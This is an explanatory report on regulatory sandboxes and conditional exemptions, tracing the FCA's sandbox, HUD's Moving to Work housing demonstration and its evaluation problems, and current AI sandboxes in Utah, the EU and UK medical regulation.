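# Regulatory sandboxes and conditional exemptions for AI: how they work and what their results prove

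## What a conditional exemption is and what it can show

A conditional exemption releases named participants from a rule for a limited time and on conditions set by a public authority. Usually, the participants must report what happens when they do something the rule would otherwise forbid. Governments have granted such exemptions to local housing agencies, financial start-ups and, more recently, companies that build or use artificial intelligence. The authority hopes to learn whether it needs the rule, or whether a looser one would do, before it changes the law for everybody.

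The oldest schemes come from US social policy, where federal officials exempted states from welfare rules and local agencies from housing rules well before anyone in finance spoke of sandboxes. Moving to Work, a public housing demonstration, dates from the 1990s and is still running. Britain later introduced the now-common term "regulatory sandbox" for a supervised scheme in which firms test a product with a regulator's guidance and often with some rules relaxed.

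Even a successful conditional exemption leaves two parties in the same position under different law. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warned in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that excusing some parties and not others can look biased or be biased. It advised agencies to treat similar parties alike, to announce how long each waiver or exemption lasts, and to revise the rule itself once they have approved many similar requests. None of its nine recommendations calls for recipients to report results. Unlike an ordinary waiver, which is granted because a rule fits the recipient badly, a conditional exemption justifies unequal treatment largely by the information it produces, so the quality of that information matters a good deal.

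### The legal forms

Labels vary between countries and between agencies. ACUS reserves "waiver" for cases where Congress has expressly allowed an agency to excuse someone, and "exemption" for cases where that power is only implied. In ordinary use, a waiver is any formal decision that a rule does not apply to a particular party. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, examined several of the other forms in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the plan for its own scheme.

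| Form | Who grants it | What stays in force | Who bears liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The agency that administers the rule, within its legal powers | Every rule the decision does not name | The participant, except under the waived rule; customers may lose claims that rest on that rule |
| Enforcement discretion | The regulator, often by general announcement | The whole rule; the regulator promises not to act on breaches | The participant, towards customers and other authorities |
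| No-action letter | The regulator, in writing, to one firm | The whole rule | The participant, towards everyone but the regulator that signed |
| Safe harbour | The legislature or regulator, in the text of a law, for anyone who meets its conditions | The rule, for anyone outside those conditions | The participant, for whatever the text does not cover |
| Regulatory sandbox | The regulator that runs it, to firms it admits | Depends on which of the other forms it uses | Normally the participant |

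A waiver changes what the law requires of its holder. Under UK financial law, the FCA may grant one only if complying with the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and the waiver would not hinder the FCA's objectives. In 2015 the FCA also could not waive rules that came from EU law.

Enforcement discretion does not change the law, so conduct that breaks it is still a breach. A no-action letter is a written form of this discretion, in which the regulator tells one firm in advance that it will not act over a described activity. The FCA planned to send these letters only where it was "reasonably satisfied" that the test broke none of its requirements. Such a letter could help a firm that was unsure of the law, but a firm that knew it would break a rule needed a waiver.

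The form of exemption a regulator chooses can affect whether customers are compensated for losses. The FCA stressed that a no-action letter does not limit a firm's liability to its customers, but acknowledged in an appendix that both letters and waivers might hamper some civil claims for damages. Under a waiver, the UK scheme that compensates customers of failed financial firms would pay only if the firm had also broken the general law, for instance through negligence. Some of the test's risk therefore shifts from the firm to its customers, unless the conditions of the exemption protect them. The FCA considered requiring every firm to cover all losses and prove it had the capital to do so, but preferred to agree protections case by case.

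A safe harbour protects anyone who meets its conditions, without an application. Because nobody selects the participants and nobody has to report anything, it yields little evidence on its own. In *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, likens the protection some sandboxes offer to a safe harbour. It adds that relief holds only in the jurisdiction that grants it, a limit that applies to every form in the table. A company with a waiver from Utah is still subject to California law, federal law and the laws of other countries.

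A sandbox is a programme that draws on these instruments. The FCA's sandbox had four: waivers, no-action letters, individual guidance on how the FCA reads a rule, and restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the test. The FCA could also add requirements. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* lists safeguards from early tests, including extra capital, penetration tests of the firm's systems, and a qualified adviser's review of automated financial advice.

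### Two things called a sandbox

*FinTech Futures*, a March 2015 report by the Government Office for Science, suggested to UK ministers that financial regulators adopt a version of the clinical trial, in which firms would pilot new products on real customers under an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and close supervision. A later chapter referred to regulator-monitored "sandboxes". According to *Science advice driving innovation*, a 2025 government case study, the Chancellor took up the idea as the "regulatory sandbox" in that month's Budget and assigned it to the FCA. The FCA published its plan in November 2015 and, according to the trade site FF News, opened for applications in June 2016, so some histories date the first sandbox to 2015 and others to 2016.

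Regulatory sandboxes spread quickly, and more than 70 jurisdictions had one by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum cites a 2025 tally of 31 national sandboxes that focus on AI, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox.

Programmers used the word "sandbox" before regulators did, to mean an isolated test environment where software can run without affecting anything outside it. The FCA's 2015 plan proposed a "virtual sandbox" of this kind alongside the regulatory one. Industry would build it, and firms would use it to try products on public or pooled data without entering the market. Firms would not need authorisation, and customers could not be harmed. The FCA also expected to have less oversight of the testing, and pointed out that a virtual sandbox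 cannot test a product on people who do not know they are in a test.

Buscemi and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. A technical sandbox is an environment for running and measuring a system outside the formal legal framework. In a regulatory sandbox, the developer and the competent authority work out together what the law requires. One can contain the other, and in Europe some probably will. A good score in an isolated environment shows how the software performed on a particular set of data, but it cannot show what happens when a rule stops applying.

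Many legal scholars treat the temporary waiver of a rule as the defining feature of a regulatory sandbox, and the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) lists "regulatory flexibility" among the typical elements. Others point to Europe's data protection sandboxes, which give only advice because EU data protection law does not permit waivers. For that reason, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, calls its scheme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox". The European Commission has adopted the broader usage, which requires a competent authority to take part but makes a departure from the rules optional. If a sandbox relaxed no rule, its results may show the value of regulatory advice, but not the effect of an exemption.

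### Three aims that people run together

Regulators usually present sandboxes first as a way to help firms. In 2015 the FCA hoped its sandbox would give firms a shorter and cheaper route to market, easier access to finance, and a better chance of getting products to the testing stage. Its conclusions after the first year, which *Science advice driving innovation* repeats, covered the same aims. The FCA was assessing its own scheme, but economists have since examined the claim about finance using comparison firms.

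A sandbox can also teach the regulator, which depends more on close contact with a few firms than on statistics. In 2024 the CNIL worked with France Travail, which was developing a generative AI tool for jobseekers. Without needing a control group, the CNIL learned enough to recommend that similar systems use standard prompts that steer users away from typing in personal details, and filters for sensitive terms.

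Evidence that outsiders can rely on is harder to get. A legislature, or a regulator in another country, wants to know what would happen if it lifted the same rule for everyone, and it cannot question the participants directly. The Government Office for Science had in mind Phase III trials, the late stage of drug testing in which researchers normally compare a treatment with a control. The FCA adopted only the supervision. In its plan, the firm and the regulator agree on a test and its measures, the firm runs the test and writes the final report, the regulator reviews the report, and the firm then decides whether to launch. The plan includes no comparison with a firm outside the scheme.

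Helping firms and learning what a rule does can require different designs. To help firms, a regulator picks promising ones, and the OECD recommends eligibility criteria for that purpose, but to learn what a rule does in general, it would want ordinary ones. Firms also like confidentiality, and the OECD notes that authorities and participants normally draw up testing plans in strict confidence, but outsiders need to read those plans. The OECD calls a test successful if it ran as planned, so a test can be successful even if nobody should sell the product.

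### The vocabulary of evidence, in one invented case

Suppose a health authority requires a pharmacist to check every repeat prescription by hand. It lets ten pharmacies leave the check to software for a year, provided they report how many wrong prescriptions reached patients. At the end of the year, they report 6 per 10,000 prescriptions.

To interpret the 6, the authority needs a baseline, a measurement from before the exemption began. Suppose it was 8. The OECD advises regulators to collect baseline data before testing starts. This is easy to neglect because people are busy with the launch, and it may be too late to collect the data afterwards.

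So errors fell by 2. But perhaps they fell everywhere, because manufacturers redesigned some confusing packaging. The authority therefore looks at a comparison group, twenty similar pharmacies that kept the hand check, and finds that their rate went from 8 to 6.5. The estimate of what the exemption did is the difference between the two changes:

(8 − 6) − (8 − 6.5) = 0.5

Three quarters of the improvement would have happened anyway.

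Even the remaining 0.5 may not come from the software. The ten pharmacies volunteered, and the authority chose the well-staffed ones, which might have improved faster under any rules. This is a selection effect, a difference in results caused by who took part. Real schemes are also highly selective. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applications it received in the first year, and 41 went on to test. Customers select themselves too. The FCA warned that if firms may test only on people who give informed consent, cautious people will stay out and distort the outcome.

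The ten pharmacies reported the figure of 6 themselves, and nobody checked it. A pharmacy that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to undercount errors. An honest one can undercount too, because the pharmacist who used to catch the errors is no longer looking. If the ten missed one error in four, their true rate was 8, so they did not improve and did worse than the comparison group by 1.5. Most sandboxes rely on self-reported data to some degree. The OECD expects participants to supply data through reports, with raw data "where possible", and recommends an independent evaluator mainly for large or complex schemes and for regulators who want a rigorous experiment.

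The ten pharmacies are large and in cities. Even if every figure is sound, a village pharmacy with one employee and an old computer might not get the same result. This is a question of external validity, meaning how far a finding holds outside the pilot, and more careful work at the same ten pharmacies would not answer it.

### Waiving the rule and waiving the audit

In the same example, an inspector visits every pharmacy in the region once a year, pulls 500 old prescriptions and compares each with what the patient received. This is a standard audit, meaning the routine inspection, score or independent review that everyone outside the pilot undergoes. Participants will probably ask the authority to exempt them from both this audit and the hand check, since both take time, and the authority could grant both requests in the same letter.

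Lifting the hand check and lifting the inspector's visit are different kinds of relief. The pilot tests the hand check by lifting it, and the inspector's visit measures the result. If the authority lifts the visit too, it has granted an audit waiver, and it is left with the pharmacies' own counts for the ten exempt pharmacies and the inspector's counts for the other twenty. Buscemi and colleagues expect that a firm leaving an EU sandbox can use its exit report as supporting evidence in later audits, so a figure that nobody checked during the pilot could later help the firm pass an audit.

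Sometimes the audit is the rule under test, because the authority suspects that yearly visits achieve nothing. It then has good reason to lift the visits, but it needs another measure of errors that covers all thirty pharmacies and does not come from them. Whether or not the audit is under test, the authority must decide which rule to suspend and who will count the errors in the meantime.

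## Moving to Work: thirty years of exemptions in US public housing

The health authority in the pharmacy example lifted one rule at ten places for one year. In contrast, the Moving to Work demonstration, run by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), lets each participant set aside many rules at once, and some of the agencies that joined in the late 1990s are still exempt. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the demonstration in 2012 and 2018, and both times it had trouble establishing what the exemptions had achieved.

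### How US housing assistance normally works

HUD funds two large programmes for low-income renters, and about 3,900 local public housing agencies run them. In public housing, the agency owns the building. Tenants generally pay 30% of their income in rent, and HUD gives the agency one sum for running costs and another for major repairs. A Housing Choice Voucher helps a family rent from a private landlord. The family pays about 30% of its income, and the voucher covers the rest of the rent up to a local limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Moving to Work (MTW)* explains that demand exceeds supply in both programmes, so most places have waiting lists. Money that an agency saves or spends on something else could therefore have housed someone on a waiting list.

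Ordinarily, a public housing agency must spend each federal grant only on its intended purpose, check every tenant's income each year and set rents by a federal formula. Under the formula, a tenant who earns another $100 a month pays about $30 more in rent. Groups that represent the agencies argue that this discourages tenants from working and from reporting what they earn, and that the calculation takes too much staff time.

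### The 1996 bargain

Congress created Moving to Work in a 1996 spending act, when public housing had a reputation for decay and rising costs. Some policymakers wanted to turn housing funds into block grants, lump sums that local officials could spend largely as they saw fit. Others feared that without federal rules local housing agencies would neglect goals such as desegregation. The Congressional Research Service describes the result as a compromise that mostly kept the existing programmes but let HUD free some agencies to try alternatives.

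The act gave the demonstration three objectives: to spend federal housing money more efficiently, to give families with children incentives to work or prepare for work, and to widen the housing choices of low-income families. It directed HUD to choose up to 30 agencies by competition and to evaluate up to 15 of them in detail, so that other agencies could copy what worked.

Participating housing agencies may pool their federal funds into a single budget and move money between vouchers and building repairs. They may also replace the rent formula. Some charge a flat rent, and others raise the rent in steps over time regardless of what the tenant earns. Agencies may also attach new conditions to assistance. Of 33 agencies with programmes under way in 2011, ten had work requirements and five had time limits of three to seven years.

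HUD cannot waive fair housing law, labour standards or the rules on demolishing and selling public housing. Participating agencies must also meet five requirements, which HUD takes from the 1996 act and writes into each agency's agreement. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2018) reports HUD's account of how it checks that agencies meet them.

| Requirement | HUD's check |
|---|---|
| Assist substantially the same number of eligible low-income families as without the demonstration | Compares the number served each year with the number when the agency joined |
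| Keep a comparable mix of family sizes | Compares the mix each year with the mix when the agency joined |
| Ensure that at least 75% of the families assisted have very low incomes, meaning no more than half the local median | Uses income data from HUD's tenant database and the agency's annual report |
| Set a reasonable rent policy that encourages employment and self-sufficiency | Reads the agency's description of its activities, their objectives and their measures |
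| Provide housing that meets HUD's quality standards | Looks at the inspection scores of the agency's public housing |

HUD still inspects the buildings, although it exempts participants from the overall performance rating that it gives other agencies.

To apply the requirement on the number of families an agency serves, HUD would need to know how many the agency would have served without its exemption. HUD can't observe that, so it uses the number the agency served when it joined the program. This baseline gets older every year, and HUD has no comparison group.

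It is also unclear what counts as serving a family. Since October 2009, all participants have been able to fund "local, nontraditional" help, such as a rent subsidy run by a partner organisation, and HUD counts the households housed this way as families served. GAO noted that such a household may get a smaller subsidy than a voucher provides, or a larger one if it is hard to house. There were 1,177 of these households in 2009 and 9,787 in 2016. The 2016 figure was about 2 for every 100 public housing and voucher homes that the participants had, so the problem is small for the programme as a whole.

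HUD received 43 applications and signed the first agreement in February 1998, after a long negotiation in which it approved each waiver separately. Several of the chosen agencies dropped out. Congress later added others by name in spending acts. Competitions from 2009 were open only to high-performing agencies with a limited number of homes. *Moving to Work Retrospective* (Galvez, Gourevitch and Docter, 2021) counts 22 participants in 2003, which together received 9% of HUD's funding to housing agencies.

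By 2017, 39 housing agencies were in Moving to Work, or 1% of all agencies. They received about $4.3 billion that year, more than 17% of the money for public housing and housing vouchers. They tend to be large and to work in expensive housing markets, so a policy that works for them may not suit an agency with 200 homes in a small town. Congress has since extended their agreements to 2028 and authorised 100 more participants.

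### One agency's year

A standard agreement, which replaced the individually negotiated contracts in 2008, sets the annual routine. In one activity under this routine, an unnamed agency in the HUD Office of Inspector General's *HUD Needs to Improve Its Oversight of Moving To Work Public Housing* (2026) decided to check the incomes of elderly and disabled people on fixed incomes every three years, and those of households with wages every two, instead of the usual once a year.

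Under the reporting rules that HUD introduced in 2013, the housing agency begins with an annual plan. In it, the agency describes the change, links it to at least one of the three objectives and cites the part of its agreement that permits it. It then chooses metrics, such as staff hours spent on income checks, and gives each a baseline and a benchmark, which is the result it expects. Because HUD classes less frequent income checks as "rent reform", the agency must also analyse the likely impact on tenants, explain how it will re-evaluate the change each year and write a hardship policy that says who can be excused. It holds a public hearing before it submits the plan.

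A coordinator in HUD's Moving to Work office reviews the plan with a checklist and collects comments from HUD's local field office and headquarters specialists. GAO's *Moving To Work Demonstration* (2012) looked at seven agencies and found that HUD staff generally followed this routine, making sure that each plan was complete and linked each activity to an objective. HUD approves the plan once the agency has dealt with the comments.

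During the year, the agency enters details of its tenants, such as their incomes and family sizes, into HUD's database. HUD's staff also visit, mainly to give advice. Within 90 days of the end of its financial year, the agency sends HUD an annual report that compares each result with its benchmark, explains any shortfall and gives the number, size and income of the households served. HUD may ask for more information before it accepts the report, and the agreement sets no deadline for acceptance.

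For the income checks, staff hours saved would have been an obvious measure. But the agency had filed the change under self-sufficiency as well as cost, and one of the figures it reported was the number of households receiving cash welfare. Few people would expect checking payslips every second year to change that number. The change could plausibly affect work, since a tenant who gets a raise can keep all of it until the next check, but earnings would show this better than welfare receipt. HUD's rules contributed to the mismatch by requiring agencies to report on self-sufficiency whenever they changed the schedule of income checks for tenants able to work.

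### Measurement arrives late

In the early years, HUD did not require a rigorous evaluation strategy and lacked basic facts about the tenants. Its database was designed for agencies that calculated rent in the standard way. Participants were allowed to calculate it differently, so HUD could not record their tenants properly until it built a separate module in 2007. For most of the first decade, the exemption unintentionally cut off data that might have revealed its effects.

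In 2004 the Urban Institute, a research organisation, found that most agencies reported modest benefits from simpler administration, but it could not isolate any effect on tenants' employment. In 2007, researchers studied eight agencies that had set time limits on assistance, but could not establish whether the limits had caused what happened to the tenants.

For its 2012 review, GAO read the latest annual reports of 30 agencies and counted more than 360 continuing activities, which the agencies tracked with over 1,000 metrics. The agencies had met the benchmark on 40% of the metrics and missed it on 17%, a success rate of about 70% where the outcome was known. For another 30% it was too early to tell, and for the remaining 13% the agencies had not supplied either the benchmark or the result. But each agency had set its own benchmarks, and HUD did not verify the results. The measures were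 also hard to compare. Of three agencies with similar self-sufficiency activities, one reported the number of participants, one reported the average income of those who finished, and one reported nothing.

HUD had also relied on the agencies to certify that they met the requirements on the number, mix and income of the families they served. It first checked the number and income requirements in 2011. All but one agency were serving at least 95% of their baseline number of families, which HUD accepted as "substantially the same", and 91% of the residents the agencies served had very low incomes. HUD did not yet have a method for checking the mix of family sizes. GAO made eight recommendations, including that HUD verify self-reported data and set performance indicators for the whole programme. HUD agreed at least in part with all of them except the one on indicators.

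Years later, HUD told its Office of Inspector General that it had begun monitoring compliance 13 years into the programme, when there were no reliable historical data for setting baselines. It therefore worked with the participating agencies to agree on the numbers. The agencies had an interest in low baselines, which are easier to match. Nobody has shown that any agency bargained for a low baseline, but this would be hard to detect without records from the time.

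In May 2013 HUD replaced the agencies' own measures with standard metrics, which it hoped would let it add up results across many agencies. Agencies now had to report every applicable metric for each activity, though they could still add their own measures. The standard metrics included cost (staff time and money saved), self-sufficiency (household income, employment and the number of households "transitioned to self sufficiency") and housing choice (new homes, shorter waits and moves to better neighbourhoods).

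Agencies' self-sufficiency results were not comparable, even when reported under the same metric name, because HUD let each agency define the term. GAO found one definition that required an income of 80% of the local median, another that required only 50%, and a third that required the tenant to pay a minimum rent of $225. Others counted a household only if it gave up government assistance voluntarily. One agency had three definitions for three activities. HUD had already concluded, when it tested the metrics in 2012, that it could not combine these figures into an overall result. It kept the local definitions anyway, arguing that job markets and services differ from place to place. GAO suggested that HUD offer agencies a short list of definitions to choose from, but HUD rejected the idea.

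In September 2024 HUD stopped requiring the standard metrics, and it explained why in a February 2026 memo to the inspector general. Agencies design their activities in "vastly different ways", so even activities that sound similar are hard to compare. Many activities began years before the metrics were introduced, so it was too late to collect baseline data. An agency may also try to raise tenants' earnings by changing its rent rules, no longer counting some kinds of income and introducing a work requirement. If earnings then rise, HUD cannot tell which change was responsible.

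Even with perfect metrics, an agency that made three changes at once and then saw average earnings rise by $1,000 could not tell which change was responsible. It could have separated the effects by introducing the changes one at a time or by applying each to a different group of tenants, but HUD did not ask for this in the 1990s. Congress has since required new participants to join in groups, each of which tests one policy that HUD selects.

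HUD now intends to judge each agency's programme as a whole, using outcome measures from its own databases, but it had not settled how to do so by February 2026. Whole-programme measures would spare agencies from reporting welfare figures for a change to income checks, and could show whether exempt agencies do better overall than others. They are much less useful to a policymaker deciding whether to end the yearly income check for every agency. According to GAO, the demonstration's ultimate purpose was to find approaches that could be applied nationwide.

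### Late reviews and large reserves

Even good metrics would have helped little while HUD was years behind in reviewing the agencies' reports. GAO found that HUD did not finish reviewing the reports for 2013, 2014 and 2015 until March 2017. HUD estimated that its Moving to Work office needed seven people to oversee 39 agencies. The office had four in 2014, two of them for only part of the year, and five in 2015. They were also negotiating an extension of the agreements.

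HUD's written procedures also lacked detail. Staff had to redo their check on very low incomes because they had used tenants' current incomes instead of their incomes at entry. The programme is meant to raise earnings, and using current incomes would count tenants whose earnings rose against the agency.

When GAO asked how HUD used the information in the reports, HUD cited occasional uses, such as drafting new rules and legislation, but could not document any regular analysis. Agencies had to re-evaluate each rent reform annually but did not have to send HUD the results. One official explained that HUD did not want to demand information it did not intend to analyse. This spared the agencies some reporting, but it also meant that HUD did not ask for some of the results that the exemptions were meant to produce.

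Once an agency pools its funds, HUD's accounting system no longer shows which source paid for which activity. Participants also have less reason to spend. An ordinary agency's voucher funding depends on how many vouchers it used the year before and what they cost, so it gets less the next year if it leaves money unspent. HUD generally bases a participant's voucher funding on its cost per home in the year before it joined, so unspent money does not reduce the next year's allocation.

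On 30 June 2017 the 39 participants held $808 million in voucher reserves, more than the $737 million held by the 2,166 other agencies that ran vouchers. Participants typically paid about $8,300 a year in voucher subsidy per household in the period GAO studied, so their reserves would have covered roughly 97,000 households for a year. That is an upper limit on the number of households wrongly left waiting, because no agency could safely spend its whole reserve and some were saving for building projects.

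Before 2016, HUD did not have the data to calculate the size of the voucher reserves, and by 2018 it still could not separate out public housing reserves. GAO recommended that HUD monitor what participants planned to do with the money. HUD disagreed, replying that the 1996 act sets no limit on reserves and that HUD already approves every activity. GAO answered that the plans HUD approved did not have to include the cost of an activity, so approval could not show whether a reserve was reasonable.

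### What the programme produced

The demonstration produced new ways of running public housing. In 2009 the agency in Keene, New Hampshire, sold most of its public housing to a nonprofit affiliate and attached vouchers to the buildings. The sale raised $5 million for repairs, as much as the agency would have received in 15 years of federal repair funding. Residents could stay or take a voucher to use elsewhere, and only 12 took one. Chicago used its pooled funding, which HUD had committed for ten years, to raise private money and replace much of its decaying public housing with new developments, many of them mixed-income.

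Many innovations were smaller. By 2011, 28 of the 33 active agencies had changed the schedule of income checks. Nearly all have used their flexibility to offer housing with support services for people such as former prisoners, victims of domestic abuse and young people leaving foster care, according to a University of North Carolina study that GAO cites. HUD consulted participants' plans and reports when it wrote a 2016 rule to simplify administration for all agencies. These cases show what agencies can do when the rules allow it, but not how tenants would have fared under the old rules.

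HUD later commissioned a retrospective evaluation from the Urban Institute, which came closer to answering that question. HUD's *Moving to Work Retrospective* presents the evaluation's six reports, which rest largely on administrative records. In the report on costs, Stacy, Leopold and colleagues (2020) tracked HUD funding and households served from 2003 to 2017 at 18 agencies that had data from before they joined. Joining did not raise the cost per household, and participating agencies served more households. In a shorter article, *Fund More, Serve More, Save More* (2020), the researchers report no evidence that agencies achieved this by lowering housing quality, making homes less affordable or serving different people.

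An agency that serves more households at the same cost each, and also builds up its reserves, must be receiving more money, as the article's title indicates. The result shows no waste on this measure, but it does not show that the exemptions met the statutory objective of reducing costs. GAO's 2018 comparison with similar agencies found higher expenses per household among participants. Both findings can be true, because GAO compared levels of spending, not changes after an agency joined.

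*Moving to Work Retrospective* (Treskon, Gerken and Galvez, 2021) found some evidence of gains in self-sufficiency and housing choice. According to HUD, the study used a comparative interrupted time series. Like the pharmacy calculation, this method compares the changes in two groups, but it measures each change against the group's own earlier trend. Households at participating agencies had slightly higher income growth, though from a lower starting point, and were slightly more likely to need only a minimal subsidy. HUD's summary also reports no difference in the quality of public housing or of the neighbourhoods where voucher holders lived.

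The evidence for wider housing choice was a rise in the share of households that were new to assistance. The rise is good for people on the waiting list, but the share is an odd measure of choice. Time limits would also raise it by moving earlier tenants out, although too few agencies had them to explain much of the increase. None of these results shows which activities helped. An evaluation of 31 smaller agencies that joined later found no significant positive effect on any of the three objectives, according to HUD's *MTW Work Flexibility Cohort Year 3 Report*.

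### The argument over flexibility

The agencies and their supporters argue that housing needs vary too much for one national rulebook. They say an agency that knows its own city can move money to where it is short, and that officials who have to justify each departure from the rules will try fewer things. In 2004 the Urban Institute concluded that strong, creative agencies had used their independence to respond better to local conditions. HUD calls the freedom to pool funds and set policy the "core tenets" of the demonstration. It says high expenses can reflect the time needed to develop new activities, extra services and the difficulty of housing people who have been homeless.

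Supporters can also cite HAI Group's industry-sponsored 2017 study, *Testing Performance Measures for the Moving to Work Program*. It found that earnings were more likely to rise at participating agencies than at similar ones, and that these participating agencies served many people whom ordinary housing assistance did not reach. They did worse than the similar agencies on administrative spending for vouchers and on the share of vouchers in use. GAO could not confirm the favourable results because its own analysis had not covered those measures.

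Tenant advocates point out that tenants are harmed if an experiment goes wrong. In July 2013, after federal budget cuts, the agency in Santa Clara County, California, raised voucher holders' share of the rent from 30% of income after deductions to 35% of income before them. For a household with an income of $1,500 a month and no deductions, that share would have risen from $450 to $525. Hardship policies are supposed to protect families who cannot manage such a change, but some advocates told GAO that most tenants did not know about them. One tenant had received an explanation that referred readers to the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules. Other tenants said they knew the policies and had no trouble with them. The 2015 annual reports included none of the hardship data that HUD required for 83 of the 194 rent changes that GAO identified in them.

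Advocates also doubt that the programme widened housing choice. PRRAC, a civil rights research group, notes in *The Moving to Work Demonstration Fails to Increase Housing Choices* that a report to Congress credited only three of 33 agencies (Chicago, Atlanta and Charlotte) with doing so. PRRAC suspects that most of the others may have made it harder for tenants to move to less poor and less segregated areas. One plausible reason is that participating agencies attach vouchers to particular buildings far more often than other agencies do, and a family cannot simply take such a voucher to another neighbourhood. The Urban Institute's finding of no difference in neighbourhood quality counts against the suspicion of harm, but it does not support the claim that the exemptions widened choice either.

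Supporters and critics also disagree about the large reserves. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *HUD Study Finds Public Housing Agencies' Moving-to-Work Status Does Not Affect Cost* notes that supporters may see the reserves as a way to preserve or add affordable homes in the long run. But a voucher now is much more useful to a family on the waiting list than a home planned for a later year.

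These disputes stem from a disagreement about the demonstration's purpose, which the Congressional Research Service describes. Some see it as a place to test specific policies, so they consider the failure to separate the effects of one change from another a serious defect. Others see it as a model for replacing the ordinary programmes with local control. On that view, the exemption needs testing as a whole, and HUD's move to whole-programme measures makes sense. Both views still require evidence of what happened to tenants. HUD told GAO in 2018 that the auditors had identified no harmful effects on tenants. GAO replied that the data were too limited for it to evaluate those effects.

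## Setting the terms: AI sandboxes now in operation

Housing agencies in the Moving to Work program had been changing their rents for years before HUD worked out how to measure the program. The authorities running the newer AI sandboxes have mostly set reporting duties before the first user arrives, though their schemes have little else in common.

Utah has the fullest public record. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets named companies use AI in ways that state rules would otherwise block, mostly in health care so far. The EU's AI Act requires national sandboxes, in which companies develop AI systems under an authority's guidance. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses its AI Airlock to work out how the rules for medical devices apply to AI products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful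 Patient Outcomes), that lets makers of some digital health devices skip the usual authorisation while they collect data on how patients fare.

### Which rules are relaxed and which are kept

Utah's legislature created the Office in 2024. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), a company can apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which lets it use an AI product despite a state law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. The agreement may reduce fines or give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty. An early agreement, from December 2024, covered ElizaChat's mental health app, which schools can offer to teenagers. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that the company had 30 days to correct the problem if the app strayed into conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold. Dentacor, which uses AI to help diagnose dental conditions, also has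 an agreement, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of drugs a clinician has already prescribed. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the pill bottle. The system compares the label with dispensing records from Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

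Normally, Utah would treat this as unlicensed practice. The agreement leaves that law in place, but the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's clinicians, promises not to act against Doctronic over the renewals. This is enforcement discretion by one agency, so patients can still sue and other authorities, including federal ones, can still act. (The SANDBOX Act, a bill in Congress, would create waivers at the federal level.)

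The Division also promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against physicians who rely on the AI, as long as they act only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells patients that a licensed clinician remains responsible and that licensing standards are "untouched". The legal standards are indeed unchanged, and clinicians can still be held liable in court. But the agency that would ordinarily discipline a careless prescriber has agreed not to do so in these cases, so the Office's monitoring has to make up for the lack of discipline.

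Doctronic's AI is also exempt from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them, but the company promises to log every decision point. Anyone checking the renewals later will depend heavily on those logs.

Privacy, data security and disclosure laws stay in force. Doctronic must tell patients they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and it may not sell their data, even anonymized. But a company's own terms of service can undercut rules that the state has kept. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated four months after the service went live, quotes Doctronic's statement that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Doctronic's terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the statement and lifting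 the cap for claims over renewals. It now says its agreements forbid broad disclaimers for medical harm and require companies to carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. Officials could have avoided the problem by asking for the terms of service with the application.

The EU offers narrower relief. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a company and the national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system before it goes on the market. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for them also took part and gave guidance. The company remains liable for damage to third parties.

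Two further articles loosen specific rules. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose. They must be building a system of substantial public interest, in a field such as health or transport, for which anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. They must also keep the data isolated and delete it afterwards. Article 60 lets companies test certain high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox if they have an approved plan and, with few exceptions, the informed consent of the people involved. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by another six.

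The Act originally set a deadline of 2 August 2026 for national sandboxes, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (January 2026) by the law firm CMS. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The sandbox deadline may also have changed, so it should be checked against the amended Article 57. The delay makes a sandbox's protection from fines less valuable for now, because a company testing a high-risk system in 2026 does not yet face those duties, but the company still gets guidance and an exit report.

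Spain opened its sandbox early, under a decree of November 2023, and admitted its first 12 high-risk systems in 2025. The companies behind these systems practised meeting the Act's requirements in advance, and Spanish officials used the exercise to write guides for others. The CMS article also describes a separate EU-level sandbox, planned for 2028.

In AI Airlock, the MHRA picks a few AI medical products and works with their makers, health service specialists and the bodies that certify devices on questions that existing device rules leave unclear. In the pilot phase, which began in 2024, these included how to detect text that a language model has made up and how to monitor a product after launch. The programme relaxes no rules and lets no company sell a product sooner than it otherwise could, so the MHRA learns where its rules fit AI badly but not what would happen without them.

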